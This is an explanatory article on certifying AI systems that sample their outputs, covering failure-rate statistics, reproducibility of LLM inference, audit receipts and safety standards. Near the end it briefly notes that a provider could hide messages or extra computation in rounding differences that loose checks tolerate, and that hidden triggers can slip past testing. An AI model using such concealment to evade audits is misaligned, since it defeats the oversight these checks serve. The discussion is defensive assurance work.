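# Certifying AI systems that sample their outputs: statistical acceptance of failure rates

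## Sampled outputs and what a failure rate means

Statistical acceptance means accepting a system when tests on a sample show, with stated confidence, that its failure rate is below a set limit. Factories have long used samples to decide whether to accept or reject batches of goods. The method matters for generative AI because a chatbot or AI agent draws each output from a probability distribution, so it can pass a test on one run and fail it on another with the same input.

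Conventional software testing expects one correct output per input. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives flight software and reactor protection as examples of fields where a system must respond the same way every time. Statistical acceptance instead allows a system to fail, but no more often than a stated limit.

### From scores to a sampled answer

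A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model uses the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the values are positive and sum to one. A separate step, called decoding, selects one token. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer ends.

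Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example of a customer-service assistant handling a refund request. The assistant has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, which divide the interval from 0 to 1 into four segments. A pseudo-random number generator then draws a number from that interval. A draw of 0.30 falls in the first segment, from 0 to 0.637, so the assistant looks up the order. A draw of 0.99 falls in the last segment, so the assistant denies the request, even though the customer, the wording and the model are the same.

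How much the draw matters depends on a setting called temperature. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists temperature sampling among the most commonly used strategies. The decoder divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, with this effect on the toy case:

| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
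| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A lower temperature gives more of the probability to the highest-scoring token and less to the rest. As the temperature nears zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the top token without a random draw. Small numerical differences between runs can still change the result. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, discard the least likely tokens before the draw.

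A model makes several hundred draws to produce an answer of several hundred tokens, and each token selected changes the scores for the tokens after it. In an agent, one different token can lead to a different database query or refund decision. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of only 20 tokens. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. The *output distribution* is the set of these probabilities for all possible outputs, given one input and fixed settings. Each test run draws one output from this distribution.

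### Failure on one input and failure in use

A failure is an output that the *judge* rejects. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the judge label each output 0 for harmless or 1 for harmful. For a given judge, each input x has a *per-input failure probability*, p(x), which is the chance that one sampled output for x is a failure. There are generally too many possible outputs to compute p(x) exactly, so testers estimate it from samples.

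If denying the refund is the only wrong action in the toy case, p(x) is about 0.08% at temperature 0.5, 1.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 2. The probability therefore depends on the settings as well as the input and the model. Nazeri and colleagues saw a similar effect of temperature in a real model. When they sampled a single prompt repeatedly, they found no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

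A measured failure probability also depends on the judge used to decide which outputs count as failures. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared their automated judge with a human scorer on 200 responses and found that the two agreed on 80% of them.

Lowering the temperature makes a system safer only where the top-scoring answer is right. Suppose the correct action in the toy case is to ask a clarifying question and anything else is a failure. Then the failure probability p(x) is 86% at temperature 1 and rises to 96% at temperature 0.5. At the greedy limit, ignoring numerical effects, p(x) is either 0 or 1 for every input. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports an average failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature 0 on a fixed set of prompts, and higher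 rates as the temperature increased.

A buyer or a regulator usually cares less about one input than about everything the system will meet. The *population failure rate* is the average of p(x) over the inputs the system will meet in use. The weights in that average come from the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of inputs in real use:

population failure rate = sum over all inputs x of (probability that x arrives) × p(x)

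Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of attempts at routine requests and 5% of attempts at disputed ones. If one request in ten is disputed, the population failure rate is 0.59%. If the share of disputed requests doubles to one in five, the rate rises to 1.08%, even though the model is unchanged.

Published evaluations choose these weights in different ways, sometimes implicitly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines its target as an average of per-input failure probabilities, but gives equal weight to each of roughly 100,000 variants of a school mathematics problem. Equal weighting is sensible for a study, but it doesn't predict what users will ask. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which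 covers the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because the test questions are themselves a sample of that population.

### Two systems with the same failure rate

An average can hide a great deal. Consider two systems:

- **System A** fails 1% of the time on every input, so p(x) = 0.01 everywhere.
- **System B** always fails on 1% of inputs and never fails on the others, so p(x) is 1 for that 1% and 0 for the rest.

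Both have a population failure rate of 1%. Rabanser and colleagues make the general point that accuracy alone cannot separate an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. The arithmetic shows how much the difference matters:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, single attempt | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate if every failure triggers one retry | 0.01% | 1% |
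| Failure rate of a majority vote over three outputs | about 0.03% | 1% |
| Chance that a failed input fails again on replay | 1% | 100% |

The retry figures assume a check that catches every failure, which real systems seldom have. With such a check, a retry helps system A because the new attempt is a new draw, but it does nothing for system B because every draw on an affected input fails. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula: if one attempt succeeds with probability s, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^K. The formula applies to a single input. Replacing s with a population average gives the right answer for system A but is far too optimistic for system B. In the paper's arithmetic experiments, with 32 attempts per problem, similar first-attempt accuracy came with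 very different shares of problems solved at least once.

Voting also depends on how failures are distributed. A majority vote over three outputs fails when at least two of them fail. This is rare if failures are scattered randomly across inputs, but certain on any input where system B always fails.

System B is easier to debug. An engineer who has found a failing input can replay it after a change and see at once whether the change worked. On system A, the same replay passes 99 times in 100 before any repair, so a clean run afterward is almost no evidence that the repair worked. System A's failures are also spread thinly across all users, whereas a system B user with an affected request never gets a correct answer, however often they retry.

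Whether a system fails can depend on chance in both the input that arrives and the output the decoder draws for it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variance from the choice of input "data variance" and the variance from the choice of output "prediction variance", and the two add up to the total. When each result is a pass or a fail, a 1% failure rate gives a total variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which is all prediction variance in system A and all data variance in system B.

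Telling the two apart therefore requires repeated samples of the same input. Rabanser and colleagues propose a consistency score, the average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the success rate on one task. It equals 1 when the system either always succeeds or always fails on each task. System B scores 1 and system A scores 0.96, so at low failure rates the score hardly separates them, and the per-input counts are more informative.

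Real models lie between the two extremes. Broadwater and Broadwater tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 safety-test prompts, sampling each prompt five times in one run and 150 times in another. The overall rate of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% at five samples to 7.54% at 150, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554. If every prompt had the same 7.5% chance of failing, as in system A, about 1,840 would have failed at least once in five tries and practically all of them in 150. If each prompt had either always failed or never failed, as in system B, about 430 would have failed in either run.

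Kim and colleagues found failures closer to those of system B. In three pairings of a model with a problem template, one value of one quantity accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. With gpt-oss-20b-low, for example, most wrong answers came when the fraction of blue balls in the problem was 2/7. The study's design favors results like these, because Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when a majority vote over several outputs was wrong, which filters out scattered errors, and they reported only pairings with enough failures to measure.

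*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each kind of question and answer. An error on one set made an error on the other 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely, depending on the model, where a ratio of 1 would mean unrelated errors. Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from consistent false beliefs in the model. The ratios rule out system A, but they do not establish this stronger claim on their own. If a fifth of the questions fail half the time and the rest fail one time in twenty, the ratio is already about 3.6, even though no question always fails.

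The mix also varies by task within the same models. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, results were steadier for each question and differed more between questions, which is closer to system B. The pattern was reversed on problems about the validity of logical arguments.

### Trials, counts and confidence

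A *Bernoulli trial* is an experiment with two possible outcomes and a fixed probability of each. One sampled output, judged pass or fail, is a Bernoulli trial. The number of failures in n independent trials, each with failure probability p, follows the *binomial distribution*:

probability of exactly k failures = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. With p = 1% and 100 trials, the chance of no failures is 36.6%, of one failure 37.0%, of two 18.5%, and of three or more 7.9%. A system that fails once in a hundred attempts on average would therefore get through more than a third of such tests without failing.

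*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for testing a claim about a whole population of inputs: draw independent prompts from the chosen distribution, run the system on each, count the acceptable outputs and compute an interval for the true rate. When every trial uses a freshly drawn input and one sampled output, the chance of failure on each trial equals the population failure rate, however p(x) varies across inputs. Systems A and B then produce the same binomial distribution of failure counts, so the tester can bound the rate without knowing which type of system is being tested. If the tester instead sampled a single input a hundred times, system B would give either no failures or a hundred.

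A certificate might read "failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence". The 1% is a bound on the system's failure rate, and the 95% *confidence level* is how often the testing method's bound would hold if someone repeated the whole test many times. Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and accepts the system only if none fails, a *zero-failure test*. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A system with a rate of 2% passes about once in 430 tests. The 95% means only that the method wrongly certifies a system at or above the limit less than 5% of the time.

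A 95% confidence level does not mean that a certified system has a 95% chance of being below the limit. If a developer submitted only systems with a 2% failure rate, very few would pass, but every one that passed would be falsely certified. A failed test does not show that a system is bad, either. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would have at least one failure in 300 trials about 26% of the time. Raising the confidence level to 99% does not change the system's failure rate, but it makes false certificates rarer and the test longer.

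## Whether bit-exact repeatability is needed

A failure-rate test does not depend on *bit-exact repeatability*, which means that the same input, settings and software always give the same output, to the last bit. Engineers can now provide it for large language models, though it slows them modestly. It helps with some assurance tasks, such as replaying a failure. It does not make failures rarer, though it may appeal to a tester who faces the hundreds of trials that certifying a failure rate can take.

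### Deliberate and accidental variation

Outputs vary for two reasons. Deliberate variation comes from the random numbers that the decoder draws to select tokens. An operator can remove it with greedy decoding, or keep it and make it repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts a pseudo-random generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, so a system can sample at temperature 1 and still repeat every output. Accidental variation comes from rounding in the arithmetic that produces the token scores, and it can remain even with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero.

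Language models use floating-point numbers, which hold a limited number of digits. The hardware rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model computes each score by adding up long lists of products, and a different order can change the score's last digits.

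Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that the order changes mostly because the batch size does. A batch is the group of users' requests that a server processes together, and its size rises and falls with traffic. The programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip (GPU), called kernels, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. Engineers had commonly blamed the GPU's many processors, which finish their work at unpredictable times, but the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a GPU, gave the same bits every time.

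*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When the batch holds one request, the kernel splits the sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When it holds four requests, there are enough sums to keep both processors busy without splitting any, so a single processor adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two results can differ in the last digits. The server would repeat its outputs exactly if the same requests arrived in the same groups, but a user can't control who else is using it.

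Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found one exception. A few kernels for compressed models add numbers in whatever order the processors finish, and these kernels gave different results even under fixed conditions.

A difference in the last digits usually doesn't change the chosen token. It can when two tokens are nearly tied, or when a random draw falls very close to the boundary between two tokens, and the rest of the answer can then change completely. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in shared batches. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but most pairs of answers diverged almost immediately after the first mismatch.

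Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B-A22B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". If a judge rejected "New York City" as too vague, the per-input failure probability p(x) would be about 0.8%, whereas exact arithmetic at temperature zero would make it either 0 or 1.

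Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. The failure rate may change by less than this, since some wrong answers may become right while right ones become wrong. But 2.5% is large enough to matter for a certificate with a 1% failure limit, so a tester should run trials under the server loads the system will have in use.

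### What identical outputs cost

A *batch-invariant* kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 of its Feynman answers were identical. It measured the slowdown separately on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version thus took 61.5% longer than the standard software, a 38% loss of throughput. Cankaya puts this loss at about 20%, but in the original post that figure applies only to matrix multiplication.

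SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, soon adopted the method, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's repeatable mode cut throughput by 24–36% on large jobs. The mode also slows every request in a batch, even if only one needs it. Their server produced 931 tokens a second with 11 ordinary requests, but 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

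LLM-42, developed by Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, avoids this by checking tokens after the server has generated them:

1. The server generates a block of candidate tokens at full speed, in ordinary shared batches.
2. The same model processes the block again in a pass of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. The server keeps the candidates up to the first mismatch, takes the checking pass's token at that position, and discards the rest. If every candidate matches, it keeps them all and gains one extra token.
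4. The server replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the checking pass, so that no rounding differences carry over to later tokens.

The user sees only checked tokens. Each check yields at least one new token, so the process cannot get stuck. Checking larger blocks is more efficient per token, but a mismatch wastes more work. With blocks of 32 tokens, the server generated 6.8% more tokens than it delivered, compared with 46.4% for blocks of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small blocks from several requests together. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, about 2% below full speed. When every request needed repeatability, it was faster than SGLang's repeatable mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other.

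Later systems have reduced the overhead further. For example, *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch layout for requests that someone may want to audit.

| System | How it keeps the order of additions fixed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Uses one order for all batch sizes | 61.5% more time |
| Gond and colleagues | Rechecks tokens in passes of fixed size | About 2% less throughput with one repeatable request in 11 |
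| Zhao and colleagues | Processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to the same size | 32.6 ms per generation step, against 19.4 ms for standard software and 88.4 ms for batch-invariant kernels |
| *BlockLock* | Fixes the batch layout | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency |
| Xin and colleagues | Fixes the batch-dependent values used to select kernels | 4% to 17% more latency per token |

The developers measured these overheads on different models and hardware, so the table does not rank the systems, but it does show that overhead is no longer a strong general objection. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also cites DeepSeek-V4, a large model whose developers made its whole training system batch-invariant and report little or no loss of speed in most matrix multiplications.

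All these guarantees apply to a fixed setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, the kernel versions, the number format and how the model is split across GPUs. Cankaya found that switching between two versions of NVIDIA's CUDA software changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. In *Grounded Inference*, O'Neill (2026) calls exact reproducibility across company computing clusters "practically infeasible" without giving up the parallel processing that makes models fast. That is a fair warning for a cluster with mixed hardware or frequent upgrades, but too pessimistic for a single fixed setup.

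### Debugging, regression tests and incidents

How much repeatability helps an engineer depends on how the failures are distributed. An engineer can reproduce a failure of system B by sending the input again, because B always fails on the affected inputs. System A fails 1% of the time on every input, so the engineer also needs the original seed and repeatable arithmetic to replay a failure at will and examine the computation that led to it.

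The replay is less useful for checking a repair. In the earlier refund example, the assistant denied the request on any draw above 0.981, so a draw of 0.99 caused a failure. Suppose a change to the model lowers the chance of denial from 1.9% to 0.9%. The assistant now denies the request only on draws above 0.991, so the old draw of 0.99 leads to a clarifying question. The replay passes even though the system still wrongly denies nearly one request in a hundred. To find that out, the engineer has to run the input many times with new seeds.

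Regression tests, which developers rerun after every change to see whether they have broken anything, raise a similar issue. If system A runs a fixed set of 200 tests, it passes them all only 13% of the time, even when nobody has changed anything. Fixing the seeds and the arithmetic gives the same result on every run. Developers can then check changes that should not affect the output, such as a reorganization of the server code, because any difference points to a mistake. Gond and colleagues add that repeatability helps developers isolate bugs that appear only with particular batches.

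A change to the model or its instructions alters the output distribution, so outputs will differ even if the system has improved. The developers then need to compare failure rates, which they cannot do by checking whether outputs match bit for bit.

After an incident, investigators first need to know what the system produced, which they can get from a stored copy of the output. Replaying the run also lets them inspect the probabilities behind each token, or change one document in the input and see whether the harmful action still occurs. To replay an AI agent's run, they also need stored copies of whatever it read from databases and websites, since those sources may have changed.

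Investigators have to rerun the input many times with new seeds to estimate how likely the incident was, because replay with the original seed only reproduces it. If the system fails every time, as system B does, they can look for what is special about the input. If it seldom fails, as with system A, the same failure could have happened to any user.

### Proof of which model produced an output

A certificate covers a particular model under particular settings. O'Neill points out that companies offering models over the internet can change the weights or the software without notice. A customer who relies on a certificate therefore needs some assurance that the provider is still running the certified system.

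If the provider records the request, the output and the conditions of the run, an auditor can repeat the computation and compare the bits. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, showed that this does not require special kernels. In his tests, ordinary software gave identical results once he fixed the hardware type, the model weights, the software versions, the way the model was split across GPUs and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it usually takes one extra number per step.

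The auditor does not have to repeat everything. If a provider has misreported a fraction f of its records, a random check of k records finds at least one mismatch with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 0.1% and k = 3,200, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is 96%. The calculation is the same as in the zero-failure test, but applied to records instead of outputs. Repeatability makes each comparison a clear match or mismatch, and checking only a sample keeps the number of comparisons manageable.

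Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on ordinary processors, so an auditor does not need to own the same hardware. Its output matched all 71 million values he compared in one type of model component. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token and make up most of the leading models.

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's commercial version, which adds penalties. The operator signs a receipt containing digital fingerprints of the output and the request, which specifies the model, software, GPU type and seed. If someone disputes the result, a committee reruns the request, and the operator loses a deposit unless at least two-thirds of the members reproduce the output exactly. Alves and colleagues see the most value where an output triggers an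 irreversible action or settles a dispute between parties who do not trust each other.

A looser comparison might be enough for an honest provider. Cankaya is concerned about a dishonest provider, which could hide messages or extra computation within the rounding differences that an approximate check tolerates. Statistical checks limit how much it can hide but do not prevent hiding entirely.

Proof of origin says nothing about quality. Systems A and B would both produce valid receipts for their wrong answers.

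### Why repeatability does not make a system safe

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that systems that sample their outputs are hard to certify for work such as running power grids, where even rare errors can be disastrous. They favor models that draw a random starting point and then transform it deterministically, so that engineers can audit and replay each step and build in limits the system cannot break.

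A language model with a fixed seed and repeatable arithmetic also uses fixed rules to turn a prompt and random numbers into an output. If such a model is still unsafe for a power grid, the problem cannot be due to a lack of determinism. The proposal by Dai and colleagues relies mainly on the built-in limits. They present their preferred models as a design pattern and do not claim that these models perform better.

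*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) draws on reproducible builds, which let anyone compile published source code and get exactly the same program. Hatta wants the same for advanced AI, so that outsiders can confirm that a model came from its declared code and data. This argument is again about origin, and mainly about training.

The simplest argument against requiring repeatability is that a system can be repeatably wrong. Suppose the operator of system A assigns one permanent seed to each input. For about 1% of inputs, the assigned seed will produce a failure, and those inputs will now fail every time, which turns system A into system B. The failure rate is still about 1%, but a retry no longer helps unless it uses a new seed.

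Repeatability also covers only the exact input tested. If a user adds a comma or rephrases a sentence, the model receives a new input with its own failure probability. The change makes little difference on system A, but on system B the new wording may be one of the inputs that always fail. Kim and colleagues found a case where most errors occurred with the fraction 2/7, and a thousand identical passes with a different fraction would not have revealed the problem.

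*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the most direct attack on deterministic inference, also objects that a single fixed output hides the other outputs a model could give, and so hides the true pattern of its failures. For example, the refund assistant always looks up the order under greedy decoding, so a tester who counts only denials as failures would see none. At temperature 1, it denies 1.9% of requests. On system B, however, one output per input is enough to show whether that input fails.

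The objection holds against testing at temperature 0 and then deploying at temperature 1. It is weaker against repeatability itself, because a tester can run the same input with 1,000 different seeds and still repeat each run. The evidence in *Stochastic CHAOS* concerns greedy decoding with one output per input, which is only one way to make a system repeatable.

### Logs, selected traffic and outside checks

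Operators have options between full repeatability and none. The least demanding is to log every request's seed, output and decoding settings, along with the conditions on Cankaya's list. This logging does not slow the service, and it lets the operator replay a rare failure of system A, provided the operator also keeps the old software and suitable hardware, or a program that can imitate them. A customer using someone else's model usually cannot record the batch size or fix the software version, so it must rely on the provider.

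LLM-42 offers another compromise, in which users mark individual requests as needing repeatable output. Gond and colleagues suggest marking requests for evaluations, safety audits and regression tests, and leaving creative requests unmarked so that their output can vary. But users have to decide in advance, so if an unmarked request causes an incident, a marked replay may give a different answer from the original. Tests that use only marked requests also measure a slightly different system from the one that handles unmarked requests.

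The third approach keeps the sampler unchanged and adds ordinary software to control how its outputs are used. In O'Neill's design, a program checks each output against fixed rules before anything else can use it. If the output fails, the program queries the model again, up to a limit such as three attempts. If every attempt fails, it stops the process, records the errors and calls in a person. O'Neill argues that this software would still be needed if outputs were repeatable, because repeating an output does not explain why the model produced it.

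A check that catches every failure would stop both systems from releasing a wrong answer. System A would almost always succeed within three attempts, while system B would refer 1% of requests to a person. Real checks miss some failures. Suppose a check misses one wrong output in ten, independently each time:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers released, one attempt | 0.10% | 0.10% |
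| Wrong answers released, up to three attempts | 0.10% | 0.27% |

On system B, each retry produces another wrong answer, which the check may wrongly accept. The 0.27% figure applies if the wrong answers differ between attempts. If system B repeats exactly the same answer, a deterministic check returns the same result each time and the figure stays at 0.10%.

The guarantee covers only rules that a program can test. A program can reliably block any refund larger than the original payment, whatever the model's failure rate, but it cannot reliably tell whether a letter to a customer is misleading. In O'Neill's own example, ordinary software tests whether the model's code runs, but the model itself checks whether the results agree with the documentation, so a tester still has to measure how often that check is wrong.

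### Which tasks need repeatability

Bit-exact repeatability is necessary when the task concerns one particular computation. Finding out how often a system fails requires only knowing its output distribution or being able to sample from it.

| Assurance task | Repeatability needed? | What the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the failure rate | No | Independent trials under the conditions of use |
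| Establish what the system produced in an incident | No | A stored copy of the output |
| Reproduce a rare random failure, as on system A | Yes | The seed and the full conditions of the run |
| Reproduce a consistent failure, as on system B | No | The input |
| Confirm that a code change left outputs untouched | Yes | Fixed seeds and repeatable arithmetic |
| Judge a change to the model or its instructions | No | Failure rates before and after |
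| Prove to a distrustful party which model ran | Yes | Signed records and re-execution |
| Enforce a rule that a program can test | No | A check on every output |

Repeatability can even spoil a failure-rate test if the tester counts identical runs as independent trials. If someone runs one input 300 times with the same seed on a repeatable system, all 300 results will be identical, so they amount to one trial. A system that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing that trial. Yet if the tester counted the results as 300 independent passes, they would appear to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

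## What standards and regulators accept

Long before language models existed, engineers argued about whether statistics apply to ordinary programs, which behave the same way under the same circumstances. The main safety standards differed on this question. Regulators of medicines and medical devices now face a version of it for generative AI.

### The dispute over software failure rates

Hardware parts wear out at unpredictable times, so engineers give each part a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that software does not corrode or suffer fatigue. Any mistake in a program is there from the first day.

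Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood argued in 2016 that software has a failure rate, even though a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur. Nobody knows when a user will next supply an input that triggers a fault, so failures in use are unpredictable. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, had earlier blamed the confusion about whether software can have a failure rate on the word "systematic", which engineers use for failures caused by design faults. The word describes how a fault produces a failure, not when the next failure will occur.

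On this view, an ordinary program is like system B in the earlier comparison, which always fails on some inputs and never on the rest. Its population failure rate is the probability that the next input is one it fails on.

Daniels and Tudor object that the calculation treats each run of a program as a Bernoulli trial, with the same probability of failure every time. They give several examples where that probability changes:

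- A program adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times, then fails on the next run because the counter has returned to zero.
- A program mishandles February 29. If it starts on March 1, 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and goes wrong the next day.
- Defects cluster. In one library of numerical routines, about 80% of the components had no known defect, so a defect in one component suggests that more are nearby.
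- A million copies of a program that each run for an hour do not show that any copy will run for two hours.

The leap-day example is less damaging than it looks. The four-year run was misleading because consecutive hours are not a random sample of dates. If the tester sets the clock to a random date in the four-year cycle before each trial, the program fails with probability 1/1,461, or about 0.07%, on every trial. Littlewood also insists that tests must be statistically representative of real use, and that a rate measured in one environment does not predict the rate in another. Similarly, in the counter example, a tester who restarts the program before every trial will never see the failure, so trials have to begin from the states that the program reaches in use.

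Clustering is a weaker objection because it does not change the chance of failure on a freshly drawn input. It matters more to an engineer deciding where to look for the next defect.

Deciding what to vary is a harder problem, and statistics cannot solve it. A tester who does not think of the date will not randomize it, and Daniels and Tudor are right that listing everything a program depends on is very difficult. A true failure rate can also conceal a disaster. The leap-day program would satisfy a limit of 0.1%, but every copy in the world would fail on the same day.

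### What changes when the software samples

Daniels and Tudor concede that a constant failure probability may be a fair assumption for a simple interlock (a program that blocks a dangerous action) that stores nothing between runs. A language model can come close to this. Its weights normally stay fixed in use, and apart from rounding differences, its output distribution depends only on the text and settings it receives. If the tester opens a new conversation for each trial, earlier trials don't affect later ones.

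Repeated samples of one input are then ordinary Bernoulli trials. The randomness comes from the decoder, so the tester can justify using probability without Ladkin and Littlewood's argument about unpredictable inputs. A claim about the whole operational profile still requires that argument, because the inputs are random too.

The objection about stored state applies again when a model is part of a larger system. An agent may keep notes between sessions or alter a database, so an error in one task can cause failures in the next. A thousand short conversations also provide little evidence of how a model behaves late in a very long one, which is the same problem as running a million copies for an hour each. Xin and colleagues found that even the load on a server can matter.

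Drawing more outputs from the same inputs does not answer the objection about the environment, because it gives no evidence about inputs the tester left out. Hidden triggers pose the same problem. Daniels and Tudor mention the flight simulator concealed in Excel 97, which appeared only after an exact series of keystrokes, and malicious code that waits for conditions its author has chosen. If a phrase triggers harmful behavior but never appears in the test, drawing more outputs will not reveal the trigger.

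### Aircraft, industrial and nuclear software

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main guidance for software on civil aircraft. It assigns each program a level based on how serious a failure would be, and higher levels call for more rigorous development and checking. Daniels and Tudor quote a warning in DO-178C that meeting a level does not imply a failure rate, so safety assessors cannot use levels the way they use hardware failure rates. DO-178C also offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as a program's structure or how quickly engineers find defects, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

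Daniels and Tudor read this as a rejection of statistical techniques for software, but the passages they quote concern only failure rates inferred from how a team developed a program. Random testing of the finished program is a different kind of evidence.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, is more favorable to statistical evidence. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, each with a numerical range for failures. For a system that acts only occasionally, the lowest level allows between one failure in 100 demands and one in 10, and the highest between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. The 2010 edition recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at the highest level. An annex lists how many failure-free trials each level needs, but the annex is informative, meaning that it is not binding.

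Nuclear engineers have used such tests. Littlewood reports that the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, had a target of one failure per 1,000 demands. Its engineers did extensive statistical testing only after licensing, so the license cannot have been based on those results.

Industries accept different evidence partly because their target failure rates differ. A tester can run several thousand simulated demands on a protection system. For flight control, Littlewood gives a requirement of one failure in a billion flight hours, which is far beyond what anyone can test before an aircraft enters service. In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote that aviation judged software "good enough" on grounds other than such testing, and they considered that assurance far from sufficient.

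Daniels and Tudor answer that, in nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software that followed DO-178B or DO-178C but failed to implement its requirements correctly. This record is impressive, but it is evidence from operating history, which Daniels and Tudor distrust when a supplier offers it for a single product. It also excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. Daniels and Tudor place the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 in that group.

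These critics of statistical testing prefer formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Tudor's company sells a tool for this. Proof works well for the interlock because an engineer can fully specify its correct behavior. No comparable specification exists for a helpful and accurate reply to a customer, so the critics have less to offer as an alternative for most of what a language model does.

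### Europe's draft rules for medicine factories

The most explicit requirement for repeatability is in *Annex 22*, a draft that would add rules on AI to the European Union's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates, consulted on the draft from July to October 2025. It covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

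The draft says that models which might give different outputs for identical inputs "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and it applies this to generative AI and large language models by name. A factory could still use them for less critical work, with qualified staff responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable.

For the models it does allow, PIC/S asks for statistical evidence. The test data must represent the full range of intended use, including rare variations, and there must be enough of it to measure performance "with adequate statistical confidence". The manufacturer has to set its acceptance criteria before testing begins. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to measure that process first. For example, if human inspectors miss 2% of defective vials, the model may miss no more than 2%. The draft sets no confidence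 level or maximum failure rate of its own.

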